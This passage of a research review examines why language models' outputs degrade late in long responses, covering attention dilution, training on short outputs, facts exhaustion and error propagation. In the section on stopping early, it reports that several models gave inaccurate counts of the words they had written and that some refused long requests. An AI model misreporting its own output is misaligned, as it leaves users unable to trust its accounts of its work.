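The attention measurements, made on the smaller Llama 2 7B, only partly fit dilution. In the attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, the share of attention going to the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost constant within each turn. Simple dilution predicts a steady fall with every token, whether the user or the model wrote it. An ordinary long response is a single turn, so this result is evidence against dilution as an explanation for its decline. However, the result conflicts with the steady fall in GPT-2 Medium, and one head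 in 12 conversations is too little data to show which pattern is more common.

### Strengthening attention to the prompt

If dilution causes the decline, giving the prompt more attention should help, especially in long outputs. Yang, Chen and colleagues add α × log(l/l_pre) to the prefix's attention scores, so the boost grows with the text. If all scores are equal before the boost, the prefix's share of attention falls as l^(α−1) when α is between 0 and 1, rather than as 1/l without the boost. When α is 1, the share levels off at one half.

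With the strongest of the three methods for GPT-2 Medium, the boost raised sentiment accuracy from 96.1% to 97.7% at 64 tokens and from 89.1% to 94.3% at 512. The larger gain at 512 tokens fits the dilution view. But perplexity, the effective number of tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 21.7 to 33.7 at that length, which usually means less natural text. In one of the toxicity tests, with Llama 2 13B, the boost helped about as much at 64 tokens as at 512, so some of the benefit comes from making the instruction stronger at every length.

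Xiang found more evidence for this interpretation. A small Qwen 2.5 model told to answer only in French did so for all 2,048 tokens in 31% of samples. Boosting its attention to the prompt by an amount that grew with the text raised this to 94%. In a larger model, the rate rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, and a constant boost with the same average strength worked just as well, so the boost didn't need to grow. The boost also raised the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although much of this was filler after the story had ended.

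Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with the simpler method of repeating an instruction. Split-softmax replaces the system prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. They set both methods to reduce accuracy on a general knowledge test by about the same amount. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition later, though repetition used more of the context.

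Mittal highlighted the formatting rule and repeated it in a reminder at the end of the prompt, which raised compliance to 90–100%. With five mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance rose from 72.2% to 100%. But the prompt with the reminder also omitted the original writing task, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The reminder came before the response began, so it would lose attention during the response just as the original rule did. Its success suggests that the rule had too little influence on the models from the start.

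### Changing how attention works

Other remedies change how attention is calculated over the whole text. One multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which widens the gaps between them. In the earlier example, if the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens, the relevant token's lead of 8 grows to 10.7 at 10,000 tokens and 13.3 at 100,000. Its weight then rises from 0.75 to 0.81 and 0.86 instead of falling.

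Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaRoPE* that the same scaling factor doesn't suit every attention head. A head that looks up one fact needs a narrow focus, while a head that gathers information from the whole text needs a broad one. Their method learns a separate factor for each head.

Sparse attention can remove dilution completely by giving irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. In sparsemax, a simple version, each weight is the token's score minus a threshold, or zero if the result is negative. The threshold is set so that the weights add up to one. A token with a lead of 8 gets all the weight, however long the text is. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used a related method to train small models to recall paired items from sequences of 64 tokens. The models still scored 95.3% at about 65,000 tokens.

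So dilution results from using softmax, and a different design can avoid it. But these experiments tested recall from long inputs, not the quality of long responses. In the summary study, a different kind of sparse attention improved the endings only slightly.

### Sharp focus and competing text

Attention heads in ordinary trained models can also stay narrowly focused as the text grows. Wang, Zheng and colleagues calculated how many tokens each head effectively attends to by dividing one by the sum of its squared attention weights. In Llama 3 8B, this number stayed between about 1 and 2 for one head at every length they tested, while for another it grew roughly in line with the length of the text. The formula for equal scores describes the second head fairly well but the first one badly. However, a narrow focus helps only if it falls on the right token. For example, a head that always attends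 to the previous word does nothing to preserve the prompt's influence.

Attention weights are also a poor measure of influence. Models often give a lot of weight to the first token or to punctuation, and Xiang found that these tokens carried no information specific to the prompt. This could explain part of the steady attention that Li and colleagues saw within each turn, since a system prompt comes at the start of the text. The same problem affects the comparison of Llama and Mistral in the summary study. *Remember-R1* (2026), which tracks how attention to an image declines as a model reasons about it, treats attention as a useful but incomplete indicator of the model's behaviour.

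Two studies tried to separate the effect of irrelevant text from the effect of length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) added irrelevant tokens to prompts and masked them so that they received no attention. Llama 3 and Mistral still lost at least 7.9% of their accuracy with 30,000 masked tokens, which suggested that length lowers accuracy even when attention isn't spread over more text. But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that masking itself causes a problem, because it leaves gaps between token positions that are longer than any the models encounter in training. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% when the model could attend to the filler and 48% to 54% when the filler was masked.

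Thousands of visible filler tokens barely lowered the score, which is hard to reconcile with simple dilution. Extra tokens would do more harm if their attention scores were close to the relevant token's. A model's own writing is more likely than neutral filler to compete in this way, because it is about the same subject as the prompt. By floor 34, the response contains 33 descriptions of other floors, many of them similar to the instruction the model needs. This explanation is more plausible than one based on length alone, but none of these experiments measured such competition inside a long response.

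Simple dilution also predicts that correct and faulty earlier text should do equal harm, because softmax depends on the number of tokens and their scores, not on whether the text is true. Xiang found some support for this in a preliminary test, where prompts faded at about the same rate whether a person or the model had written the text that followed. The rising entropy that Cao and colleagues measured in models' own text is evidence against it, because dilution alone should also have made human text of the same length harder to predict. Experiments with corrected history test the prediction more directly by replacing a model's mistakes while keeping the amount of earlier text the same.

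## The view that models are trained on outputs that are too short

Language models learn to read very long texts, but the example responses in their fine-tuning data are mostly short. On this view, quality falls late in a response because the model has gone beyond the lengths it was trained to produce. The model may have seen few examples of good writing at that length, or its attention may work badly at positions that were rare in training.

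### How fine-tuning limits the length of responses

In 2024, models could take in more than 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than 2,000 words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None wrote much more than 2,000 words. Requests for more than 10,000 words produced shorter texts on average, because the models refused more often.

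To find the cause, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on three versions of the same 180,000 examples, each of which left out responses above a different length.

| Longest response in the training set | Share of examples kept | Longest output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

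The last two training sets differ in less than 2% of their examples, yet the longest output doubled. This is good evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model when to stop, even if its pre-training data included much longer texts. But the experiment measured only length, so it doesn't show whether the writing gets worse as a response nears the longest trained length.

Training on longer examples isn't always enough. In another test, Bai and colleagues took 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pre-training data and had a model write an instruction for each. After fine-tuning on these pairs, GLM-4-9B still wrote less than a third of the requested length when a prompt asked for more than 4,000 words. They blame messy source texts and the model's instructions, which didn't resemble real requests.

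### What longer examples did for quality

Bai and colleagues succeeded by having GPT-4o write the examples in pieces. It first planned each text, with a word count for each paragraph, and then wrote one paragraph at a time with all the earlier ones in its prompt. This produced texts of up to about 20,000 words. The researchers added 6,000 such examples to the ordinary fine-tuning data, and the resulting LongWriter models could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single response.

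The way training averages the loss also had to change. If each response counts equally, a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. Late positions then have little influence on training, even when the data contain long responses. Giving every token the same weight led to better long outputs.

GPT-4o scored the quality of the responses out of 100, with instructions to ignore their length:

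| GLM-4-9B, by requested length in words | Under 500 | 500–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | Over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1 | 79.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| With long examples | 86.2 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| With long examples, then DPO | 88.2 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 81.6 |

The long examples helped most with requests for more than 2,000 words, as the view predicts. However, the model trained without them gave much shorter answers to those requests, so the table compares short texts with long ones. The biggest improvement, 18 percentage points, was in "breadth and depth", where a short answer is at a disadvantage. The scores therefore don't show that any given page became more reliable.

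*HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reached a less favourable conclusion. It tested about 30 models on five kinds of writing task and scored them on a scale where 0 is an acceptable response and 100 is the maximum. The LongWriter version of GLM-4-9B wrote 3,158 words on average and scored 8.3, while the ordinary chat version wrote 1,212 words and scored 13.9. Suri-I-ORPO, another model trained for long writing, scored −83.6, against 10.0 for the Mistral model it was built from. One of Suri-I-ORPO's articles kept repeating the same sentence about satellites.

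LongWriter's results on the separate tasks don't suggest that greater length lowered its quality. It beat the chat version at continuing stories and at writing from a prompt, where it averaged more than 3,000 words. Its overall score was lower mainly because of its summaries, which scored −35.0 against the chat version's −5.4 and averaged only 439 words. Without the summaries, the two models would have almost the same overall score.

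Training models to handle longer inputs didn't improve their writing either. Que and colleagues compared three open models with versions adapted for longer inputs, and the adapted versions all scored lower. GLM-4-9B's score fell the most, from 13.9 to −21.2.

### Stopping early and misjudging length

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, gave 26 models requests for anything from 16 to 8,192 words. If a response misses an exact target by a fraction d of the requested length, its score is

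100 × e^(−5d) if it is too short, or 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long

A response half the requested length scores 8, and one 50% too long scores 37. When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60, and none consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, models refused or cut the response short in more than 10% of cases on average.

Many models also gave inaccurate counts of the words they had written. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked for a word count at the end of each text, models tended to exceed short limits and report fewer words than they had written. With long limits, they wrote too little and reported more words than they had written. GLM-4-9B's chat version reported the number in the instruction even when its text was a very different length.

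A model may also stop early because it has no accurate count of its own words. Without one, it can't aim for 8,000 words, even if it has been trained on responses that long. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found refusals in a model that had only been pre-trained, so fine-tuning isn't the only cause of refusals.

Longer training examples helped. On requests for 8,192 words, two LongWriter models scored 22 and 32 points higher than the models they were built from. But they did not reliably write to the requested length. He et al. ran the same prompts five times and found that the standard deviation of LongWriter's output length reached 103% of its average.

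### Reinforcement learning for long outputs

Reasoning models made long outputs much more common, because reinforcement learning trains them to write out their working before they answer. Que and colleagues report that OpenAI's output limits rose during 2024, from 4,096 tokens for the first GPT-4o to 65,536 for the reasoning model o1-mini. In the LIFEBENCH tests, the reasoning model o3-mini followed length instructions best, ahead of the models trained specifically for long writing. Some reasoning models draft a response in their reasoning, count the words and revise it, which works for short texts but not for long ones.

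Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, applied reinforcement learning to long writing directly. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B without any example responses, using three rewards in equal parts:

- The length reward is highest when the response falls within a target range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay.
- The quality reward comes from a model trained on human preferences between texts.
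- The format reward penalises repetition, because a model could otherwise reach the target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

They compared the results with fine-tuning on a mixture that included the LongWriter examples. The ratings below come from pairwise comparisons with six other models on 100 writing tasks, and a higher rating is better.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 964 |
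| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning before writing | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 1,221 |
| Extra pre-training on books and reports, then fine-tuning | 971 |
| Extra pre-training, then reinforcement learning with reasoning | 1,447 |

Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning only when the model reasoned first, so practice with long outputs alone doesn't explain the improvement. Reinforcement learning should also reduce exposure bias. Only 40% of the tasks called for more than 2,000 words.

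LongWriter-Zero did much worse in a later test of story writing in *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 gave each story up to 100 points for its strengths and subtracted points for faults, so scores could be negative. LongWriter-Zero averaged 10.4 when asked for 1,000 to 2,000 words and −41.2 when asked for 8,000 to 12,000. It repeated itself heavily and often wrote far more than requested.

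The model's average length ratios imply that it wrote roughly 9,000 to 10,000 words for almost any request above 2,000 words, so it seems to have learned to write long responses but not to match the requested length. Its output was close to the 14,000-token limit used in its training, although a cap on output in the test could produce the same plateau.

Better writing scores don't require longer outputs, either. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, also trained with reinforcement learning, that scored 0.733 on the HelloBench tasks with responses averaging 1,835 words. LongWriter-Zero scored 0.713 with responses averaging 2,712 words.

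Not all models stop early anymore. In the POLARIS test, GPT-5.4 wrote 94% of the requested length on the longest stories and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 109%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote only 57%, and the open model Gemma 4 31B wrote 36%.

### Positions that seldom occur in training

A model may also handle late positions badly because few or no training texts reached them. Many models mark position with rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates parts of each token's internal representation by angles proportional to its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the difference between their angles, which is determined by how far apart the tokens are.

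Some parts rotate quickly and others slowly. A part that needs 20,000 tokens for a full turn turns only 147 degrees over a training text of 8,192 tokens. Two tokens 16,000 positions apart differ by 288 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained small models on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. The table shows how often they retrieved a single fact from the text:

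| Design | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, RoPE | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same model, with rotations slowed and attention sharpened (YaRN) | 100% | 99% | 92% | 44% |
| Full attention without the slow rotations (HoPE) | 100% | 99% | 75% | 0% |
| The same model, with attention sharpened as the text grows | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Sparse attention (HiLS) with HoPE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

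The model with ordinary RoPE failed completely at twice its training length. YaRN restored much of the accuracy without retraining, so the unfamiliar angles were probably a major cause. Sharpening attention restored the HoPE model's performance, which suggests that attention dilution also contributed and that the two explanations overlap.

Removing the position encoding didn't solve the problem. A HiLS model with no position encoding still learned to infer positions, and it came to rely too heavily on the positions within its training length. As training went from 10,000 to 30,000 steps, its average accuracy on three tasks rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000 tokens.

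HiLS with HoPE still retrieved the single fact 99% of the time at 512,000 tokens, about 64 times its training length. So how far a model can go beyond its training length depends on its design. HiLS succeeded partly because it consistently gave the top rank to the passage with the answer as the text grew, while a rival sparse design increasingly failed to do so.

These models had only 345 million parameters, and they retrieved short answers from long inputs instead of writing long responses. Unfamiliar positions also can't explain the weak endings in the summary study by Yang, Yoon and colleagues, because a long summary of a 7,000-token article ends before token 9,000, and Llama 3.1 is built for texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

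### Reasoning chains longer than those in training

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out more steps than they saw in training. In the artificial tasks they used, a model starts from a known state, applies a series of actions and writes down the state after each one. The theory covers a model with one layer and no position encoding.

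How far beyond its training length the model can solve problems depends on the type of action. Suppose the state is the position of a dial with six settings, and each action rotates the dial. For any two settings, exactly one of the six rotations takes the dial from the first to the second. Models trained on short problems of this kind can solve much longer ones.

In another example, the state is the position of a ball under one of five cups, and each action rearranges the cups. There are 120 rearrangements, and 24 of them move the ball from any given cup to any other. Here the theory guarantees success only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. The model learns a less focused form of attention, and irrelevant steps interfere as the chain grows.

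Training the model on its own solutions lets it solve longer problems. A model that can solve problems of one length produces training examples for the next round, after which it can solve problems twice as long. In experiments, each round moved the drop in accuracy to a greater length, as training-length mismatch predicts. Every step is of the same kind, so later steps are no harder in themselves. But the list of actions in the prompt grows along with the answer, so output length isn't the only thing that changes.

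### Does the decline start at the trained length?

If quality declines because models are trained on outputs that are too short, it should start to fall near the longest trained length, and training on longer outputs should move that point. POLARIS partly tests this with natural text. Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B by reinforcement learning on about 1,400 prompts, each with a human-written story of no more than 4,000 words. They then asked the model for stories of up to 12,000 words, using 30 prompts for each range of lengths.

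| Story quality, by requested words | 1–2K | 2–3K | 3–4K | 4–6K | 6–8K | 8–12K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 66 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 67 | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 66 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 67 | 63 | 56 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 41 | 33 | 31 | 19 | −1 | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B after POLARIS training | 58 | 56 | 59 | 51 | 46 | 44 |

The scores for human-written stories stay roughly level, so the judge doesn't simply mark down long stories. After POLARIS training, the model's scores hold steady up to 4,000 words and then fall, as the view predicts. But Claude Opus 4.6's scores start to fall at the same point, and nothing suggests that it was trained only on outputs of up to 4,000 words. The prompts in that range may partly explain the drop.

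The size of the improvement is harder to reconcile with this view. Training on stories of up to 4,000 words raised the score by 17 points for the shortest requests and by 56 for the longest. If a lack of long examples were the main problem, training on shorter ones should have helped the longest stories least. For the longest requests, the trained model wrote only 72% of the requested length, compared with 88% for the original, which may account for some of the gain. Even so, its stories were about 7,000 words long, well over the length of any story it was trained on.

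Rajendhran and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model directly on the human stories. It wrote about 6,000 words on the shortest requests, nearly four times the requested length, and the quality was very poor. So the longest training example doesn't always limit output length the way it seemed to in the LongWriter experiment.

Short responses are also a problem for the view. In the summary study, endings were weaker even in summaries of 150 to 290 words. 72% of the GLM-4 training examples were no longer than 500 words, so if the tested models had similar training data, these summaries were well within the lengths they were trained on.

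The POLARIS scores cover whole stories, and longer stories need more plot, so the scores can't separate the effect of trained length from that of harder content. To test trained length directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on responses of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, as Bai and colleagues did. Each model would then do the same long copying task, like the one Kutomanov used, with software that stops it from ending early. If trained length is the cause, errors should start to rise at a different point in each model, rather than at the same point in all three.

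## The view that the later content is harder to get right

On this view, quality falls toward the end of a long response partly because the claims there would be hard to get right anywhere in it. A biography, for example, usually opens with the person's name, birth date and occupation, and leaves minor awards and family details for later. A model that writes a longer biography therefore has to include more facts that it knows less well. For factual writing, researchers use the term "facts exhaustion" for the idea that a model states its most reliable knowledge first and must use less certain knowledge as it goes on.

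If quality falls because the model runs out of facts it knows well, moving a fact from the start of a response to the end should not change its reliability. The fact should become less reliable if the cause is instead earlier mistakes, diluted attention or short training examples.

### Longer biographies by GPT-4o

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, and measured factual precision, the share of a response's atomic facts that outside sources support.

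Their checker, BAFE, uses a language model to compare each fact with a Wikipedia page, and searches Google if the page doesn't support it. Three people also judged 786 facts, and BAFE's verdicts matched the majority's 89.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for FActScore. BAFE's mismatch rate, about one fact in ten, is still as high as the error rates in the results. If BAFE often fails to find support for obscure facts that are true, it will exaggerate the decline, because longer responses contain more obscure facts.

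| Requested length | Precision of the whole biography | Implied precision of the added words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | – |
| 200 words | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 89.4% |

In the descriptions of other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The last column of the table is a calculation from the other two. It assumes that a longer biography repeats the facts of the shorter one and adds new ones at the same rate per word. If precision is P₁ at n₁ words and P₂ at n₂ words, the precision of the added text is

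(n₂P₂ − n₁P₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

On these assumptions, almost all of the fall comes right after the first 100 words, and reliability then stays about the same. A separate test that scored individual sentences shows a similar pattern, with precision of 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. This looks more like an opening made up of very safe claims, followed by ordinary text, than like knowledge steadily running out.

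### Three tests of the cause

Zhao and colleagues then used the biographies to test three explanations: earlier errors, a longer preceding text and facts exhaustion.

| Change | Text scored | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence made false | All later sentences | 90.79% | 91.17% |
| "Early life" section lengthened from 100 to about 400 words | "Career" section | 92.50% | 92.26% |
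| "Personal life" section lengthened from about 150 to 450 words | "Career" section | 92.49% | 92.79% |
| 400 words on one topic changed to 200 on each of two (early life, career) | Whole response | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| The same change (early life, personal life) | Whole response | 82.49% | 85.35% |

In the first test, the researchers altered a detail in the opening sentence, such as the birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the later text didn't fall. They also measured whether errors cluster, and found a correlation of about 0.1 between one fact and the next, and almost none between facts further apart. Even a correlation of 0.1 matters when errors are rare. If 9.5% of facts are wrong overall, a fact is wrong about 18.5% of the time after an error and 8.6% of the time after a correct fact. Some of this clustering probably comes from the scoring, because one false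 sentence can produce several false atomic facts.

In the second test, GPT-4o wrote a section on one part of a person's life and then a 200-word section on the person's career. Only the career section counted toward the score. A longer first section changed the career section's precision by 0.24 points in one version of the test and 0.30 in the other, in opposite directions.

The third test compared pairs of prompts that covered the same two topics. In one pair, each prompt asked for 400 words on a single topic. In the other, each prompt asked for 200 words on each topic, and the two prompts put the topics in opposite orders. Splitting the words between two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points, depending on the topics.

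This is the best evidence for facts exhaustion, because responses in both conditions have the same requested length and cover the same topics. The calculation used for the first table implies that, for early life and career, the second 200 words on a topic were about 84% accurate, compared with 88% for the first 200. An ordinary biography can avoid much of this fall by moving to another part of the person's life, which may be why its precision levels off.

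### How far the inference goes

Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the decline, and that error propagation and long context are not. This is reasonable for the biographies they studied, but they tested only GPT-4o, and mostly on responses of 500 words or less. A preceding section of 400 words is too short to test attention dilution properly. Wu and colleagues found that rule-following in the long documents they studied began to fall only after about 4,000 tokens.

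The planted error was also mild. It lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%, so most of the sentence stayed true, and a model can describe an actor's films without using the birth date. The result shows that one small error doesn't spoil a biography, but not what happens after ten errors or after one that the rest of the response depends on.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested errors of the second kind. They asked three models, including GPT-OSS-120B, 200 obscure factual questions, and kept 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one or a different wrong one, and had the model write the rest of the answer again.

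Inserting the right fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. Some of that fall was inevitable, because the sample included only answers in which the model had already elaborated on a mistake. A fairer comparison is between the right fact and a different wrong one. Among the 97 answers that the model continued after both replacements, 45% had a later error after the right fact and 39% after the wrong one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Correcting the first fact therefore prevented no more later errors than replacing it with another falsehood.

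When Sadi and colleagues asked each question again on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. They had already failed these questions, so a low score was likely, but the result suggests that the models lacked the knowledge and that a bad start was not the only cause of their errors. The continuations were also about obscure subjects, where a model may make mistakes whatever comes before.

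Zhao and colleagues inferred facts exhaustion from GPT-4o's behaviour, and they acknowledge that they couldn't observe the model's knowledge running out. A request for 400 words on someone's early life could also encourage the model to pad its answer, even if it could have stated more true facts. One of their examples is hard to explain by exhaustion. In a 200-word biography of an Indian judge, GPT-4o wrongly dated an appointment to 2009, though it had given the date as February 2010 in an earlier 100-word version. If the 100-word version was right, the model had the correct date and still got it wrong in the longer text.

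### Running out of things to describe

Pictures make the idea easier to test because researchers can list what is in them. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* used 500 photographs and three models that describe images: LLaVA 1.5 7B, Qwen VL Chat and MiniGPT-4. Objects that aren't in the picture tend to appear late in the description.

In one test, the researchers cropped each photograph to the central third of its area. In another, they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes left the model with fewer real objects to mention, and it invented objects earlier in its responses. It invented them even earlier when the prompt contained more description. Length alone can't explain this, because the errors moved towards the start of the response. The model probably keeps describing after it has mentioned everything it can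 recognise, and it reaches that point sooner when there is less to describe.

A weakness of the cropping test is that cutting off parts of objects may make them harder to recognise, which would add errors throughout the description and move the errors' average position towards the middle. The test with extra sentences doesn't have this problem because the photograph stays the same.

The invented objects followed a pattern. The researchers gave each model five different prompts for every photograph, and about 70% of the mentions of invented objects were of an object the model also invented under another prompt. The models seem to fall back on things that would plausibly be in such a scene.

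A model's attention focused on the right area of the image when it named a real object and scattered when it named an invented one. This complicates the attention explanation for weak endings, because scattered attention may cause an error, but it may also result from having nothing left in the image to attend to.

### Lists with too few right answers

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) created a similar shortage with lists. They wrote 95 questions with no more than 15 right answers each, and prompted models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families to give 25 answers to each. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five.

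The models almost always gave right answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. This happened with every model and set of questions, and the order differed from random with p below 10⁻⁸ each time. Part of the pattern is automatic, since an item can only count as a repetition if it has appeared before. But the scoring doesn't force right answers to come before invented ones, so this part of the order is good evidence that models tend to give their best-known answers first.

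The models still continued past the right answers when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number 25 from the prompt, so requests for too many items aren't the only cause. The average number of invented answers rose from 2.9 in small Pythia models to 6.2 in large ones, while repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7. A larger model's mistakes may therefore be harder to notice, because a plausible false answer looks more like a true one than a repeated line does.

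### Confidence in early and late facts

If models begin with the facts they recall most reliably, their confidence should be lower for later claims. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, tested this by asking models to judge claims from biographies they had generated. They began with 183 ChatGPT biographies in which people had marked each claim as supported or unsupported, and found that unsupported claims were more common in later sentences.

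They then turned each claim into a question with a proposed answer, and asked ChatGPT whether the answer was true or false. When they added "none of the above" as a third option, it no longer accepted many of the correct answers. This happened more often with claims from later in the biography. These claims were all true, so the result can't come from later text containing more errors. It suggests that ChatGPT was less certain of later facts even when it got them right.

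The evidence for this view is weaker in more capable models. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and others were most accurate at the start, but their judgements of their own claims changed little with position. In Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, even accuracy was nearly level, although Tu and colleagues counted more unsupported claims near the end. The way they grouped sentences can by itself produce such a rise, because the last fifth of a six-sentence biography contains two sentences and each of the other fifths contains one.

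Tu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant passages from Wikipedia. The models made far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose towards the end. This is some evidence against facts exhaustion, since the models no longer had to rely on memory. But the grouping may account for some of the rise, and a model can run out of useful passages just as it can run out of knowledge.

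*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared several measures of confidence in responses from open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. It divided the claims in each response into five equal parts. When the models judged their own claims, confidence fell from the first part to the last. It also fell in a version of the test that showed the model each claim without the response it came from, so the fall must come from the claims and not from the length of the text around them.

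That fits the view well, but it doesn't show why the later claims were less certain. If earlier mistakes led a model to write more false claims near the end, the model might also give those claims lower scores afterwards. The test by Tu and colleagues avoids this problem by separating true claims from false ones.

The researchers got a different curve when they sampled several responses to the same prompt and counted how many supported each claim. By this measure, confidence was lowest in the middle. Their explanation is that openings and conclusions contain general statements, such as that a person is famous, which recur in nearly every sample, while the specific details come in between. So the hardest content isn't always at the end, and a response that closes with a general summary may end with easy content.

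### When the question sets the order

A model can't put its best-known facts first if the user decides the order. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* tested 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 questions, each of which asked for five facts about one topic. Accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth, a steep decline for such short responses.

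The result may still be compatible with facts exhaustion, because another language model, o3-mini, wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have asked about the most prominent facts first. When the same questions were asked one at a time, most of the tested models answered between 30% and 50% correctly. The first fact in a long answer was right more often than that, which suggests that the first questions were easier. Comparing accuracy on the separate questions by their order in the long question would show whether they were. If that accuracy also falls from 51% to 30%, the position in the response has no effect.

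The models also tended to get facts right or wrong in runs. After four correct facts, the next one was right 57% of the time, and after three wrong ones, only 24% of the time. This could mean that errors lead to more errors, but it could also reflect the choice of topics. Half the topics came from the most viewed Wikipedia pages in the sample and half from the least viewed, so a model that gets several facts wrong is probably writing about an obscure subject.

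### Differences between subjects

If the order of content matters more than length, the decline should depend on the kind of text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that whether later claims are more or less accurate depends partly on the subject area. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in hallucinations towards the end of responses, although few of its responses had more than 12 claims. Differences in content explain both results more easily than a harmful effect of length on every response would.

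Accuracy differed by topic in the GPT-4o biographies. Career sections of 200 words were about 92.5% accurate. Responses that covered both early life and career averaged 88.3%, which implies about 84% for early life if each topic supplied the same number of facts. A biography in chronological order could therefore become more accurate after the section on early life.

### Declines that harder content can't explain

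Running out of facts best explains the decline when a model writes from memory and chooses what to include. It explains much less when every step of a task is equally hard. In the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used, accuracy per step still falls, even though the last addition is no harder than the first. Rule-following also declined over the skyscraper plans in Wu and colleagues' study, even though the special instructions were assigned to random floors.

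In summaries, the source document supplies all the facts, and human-written summaries did not end with the same drop in accuracy.

The entropy measurements by Cao and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the view. If the later parts of articles and stories were inherently harder to get right, models should have become worse at predicting human text as it went on, but they did not.

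## Whether earlier errors cause later ones

When every step of a task is equally hard, the content cannot explain a rising error rate per step. The model's earlier mistakes may be causing later ones, or the cause may be the length of the text. Experiments that correct the earlier mistakes in the text can distinguish between these causes.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for self-conditioning. Suppose a step fails with probability q when everything before it is correct, and each earlier error adds c to that probability. The failure rate at step t is then about

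q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

If q is 1% and c is 2 percentage points, the rate rises from 1% at the first step to 2.6% at step 50 and 7.1% at step 100. A 100-step response then contains about three errors on average instead of one. The formula is only an illustration, and the paper does not fit q or c to data.

However, c doesn't affect the chance of a flawless response, because self-conditioning only adds errors to responses that already contain one. Tests that count only flawless responses therefore can't detect self-conditioning.

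### Declines steeper than a constant error rate

If the error rate is constant, the logarithm of the chance that a whole response is correct falls in a straight line as the response gets longer. A model that gets 90% of its 1,000-token outputs entirely right should get 43% of its 8,000-token outputs entirely right, since 0.9⁸ is 0.43. Ye and colleagues drew such lines from the shorter LongProc tasks, and most models scored below them on the longer tasks.

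Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception on two tasks, Path Traversal and Theory-of-Mind Tracking. In Theory-of-Mind Tracking, people and objects move between rooms, and after each event the model records where one person believes an object is. From the smallest size to the largest, the prompt doubles in length while the output grows sixteenfold.

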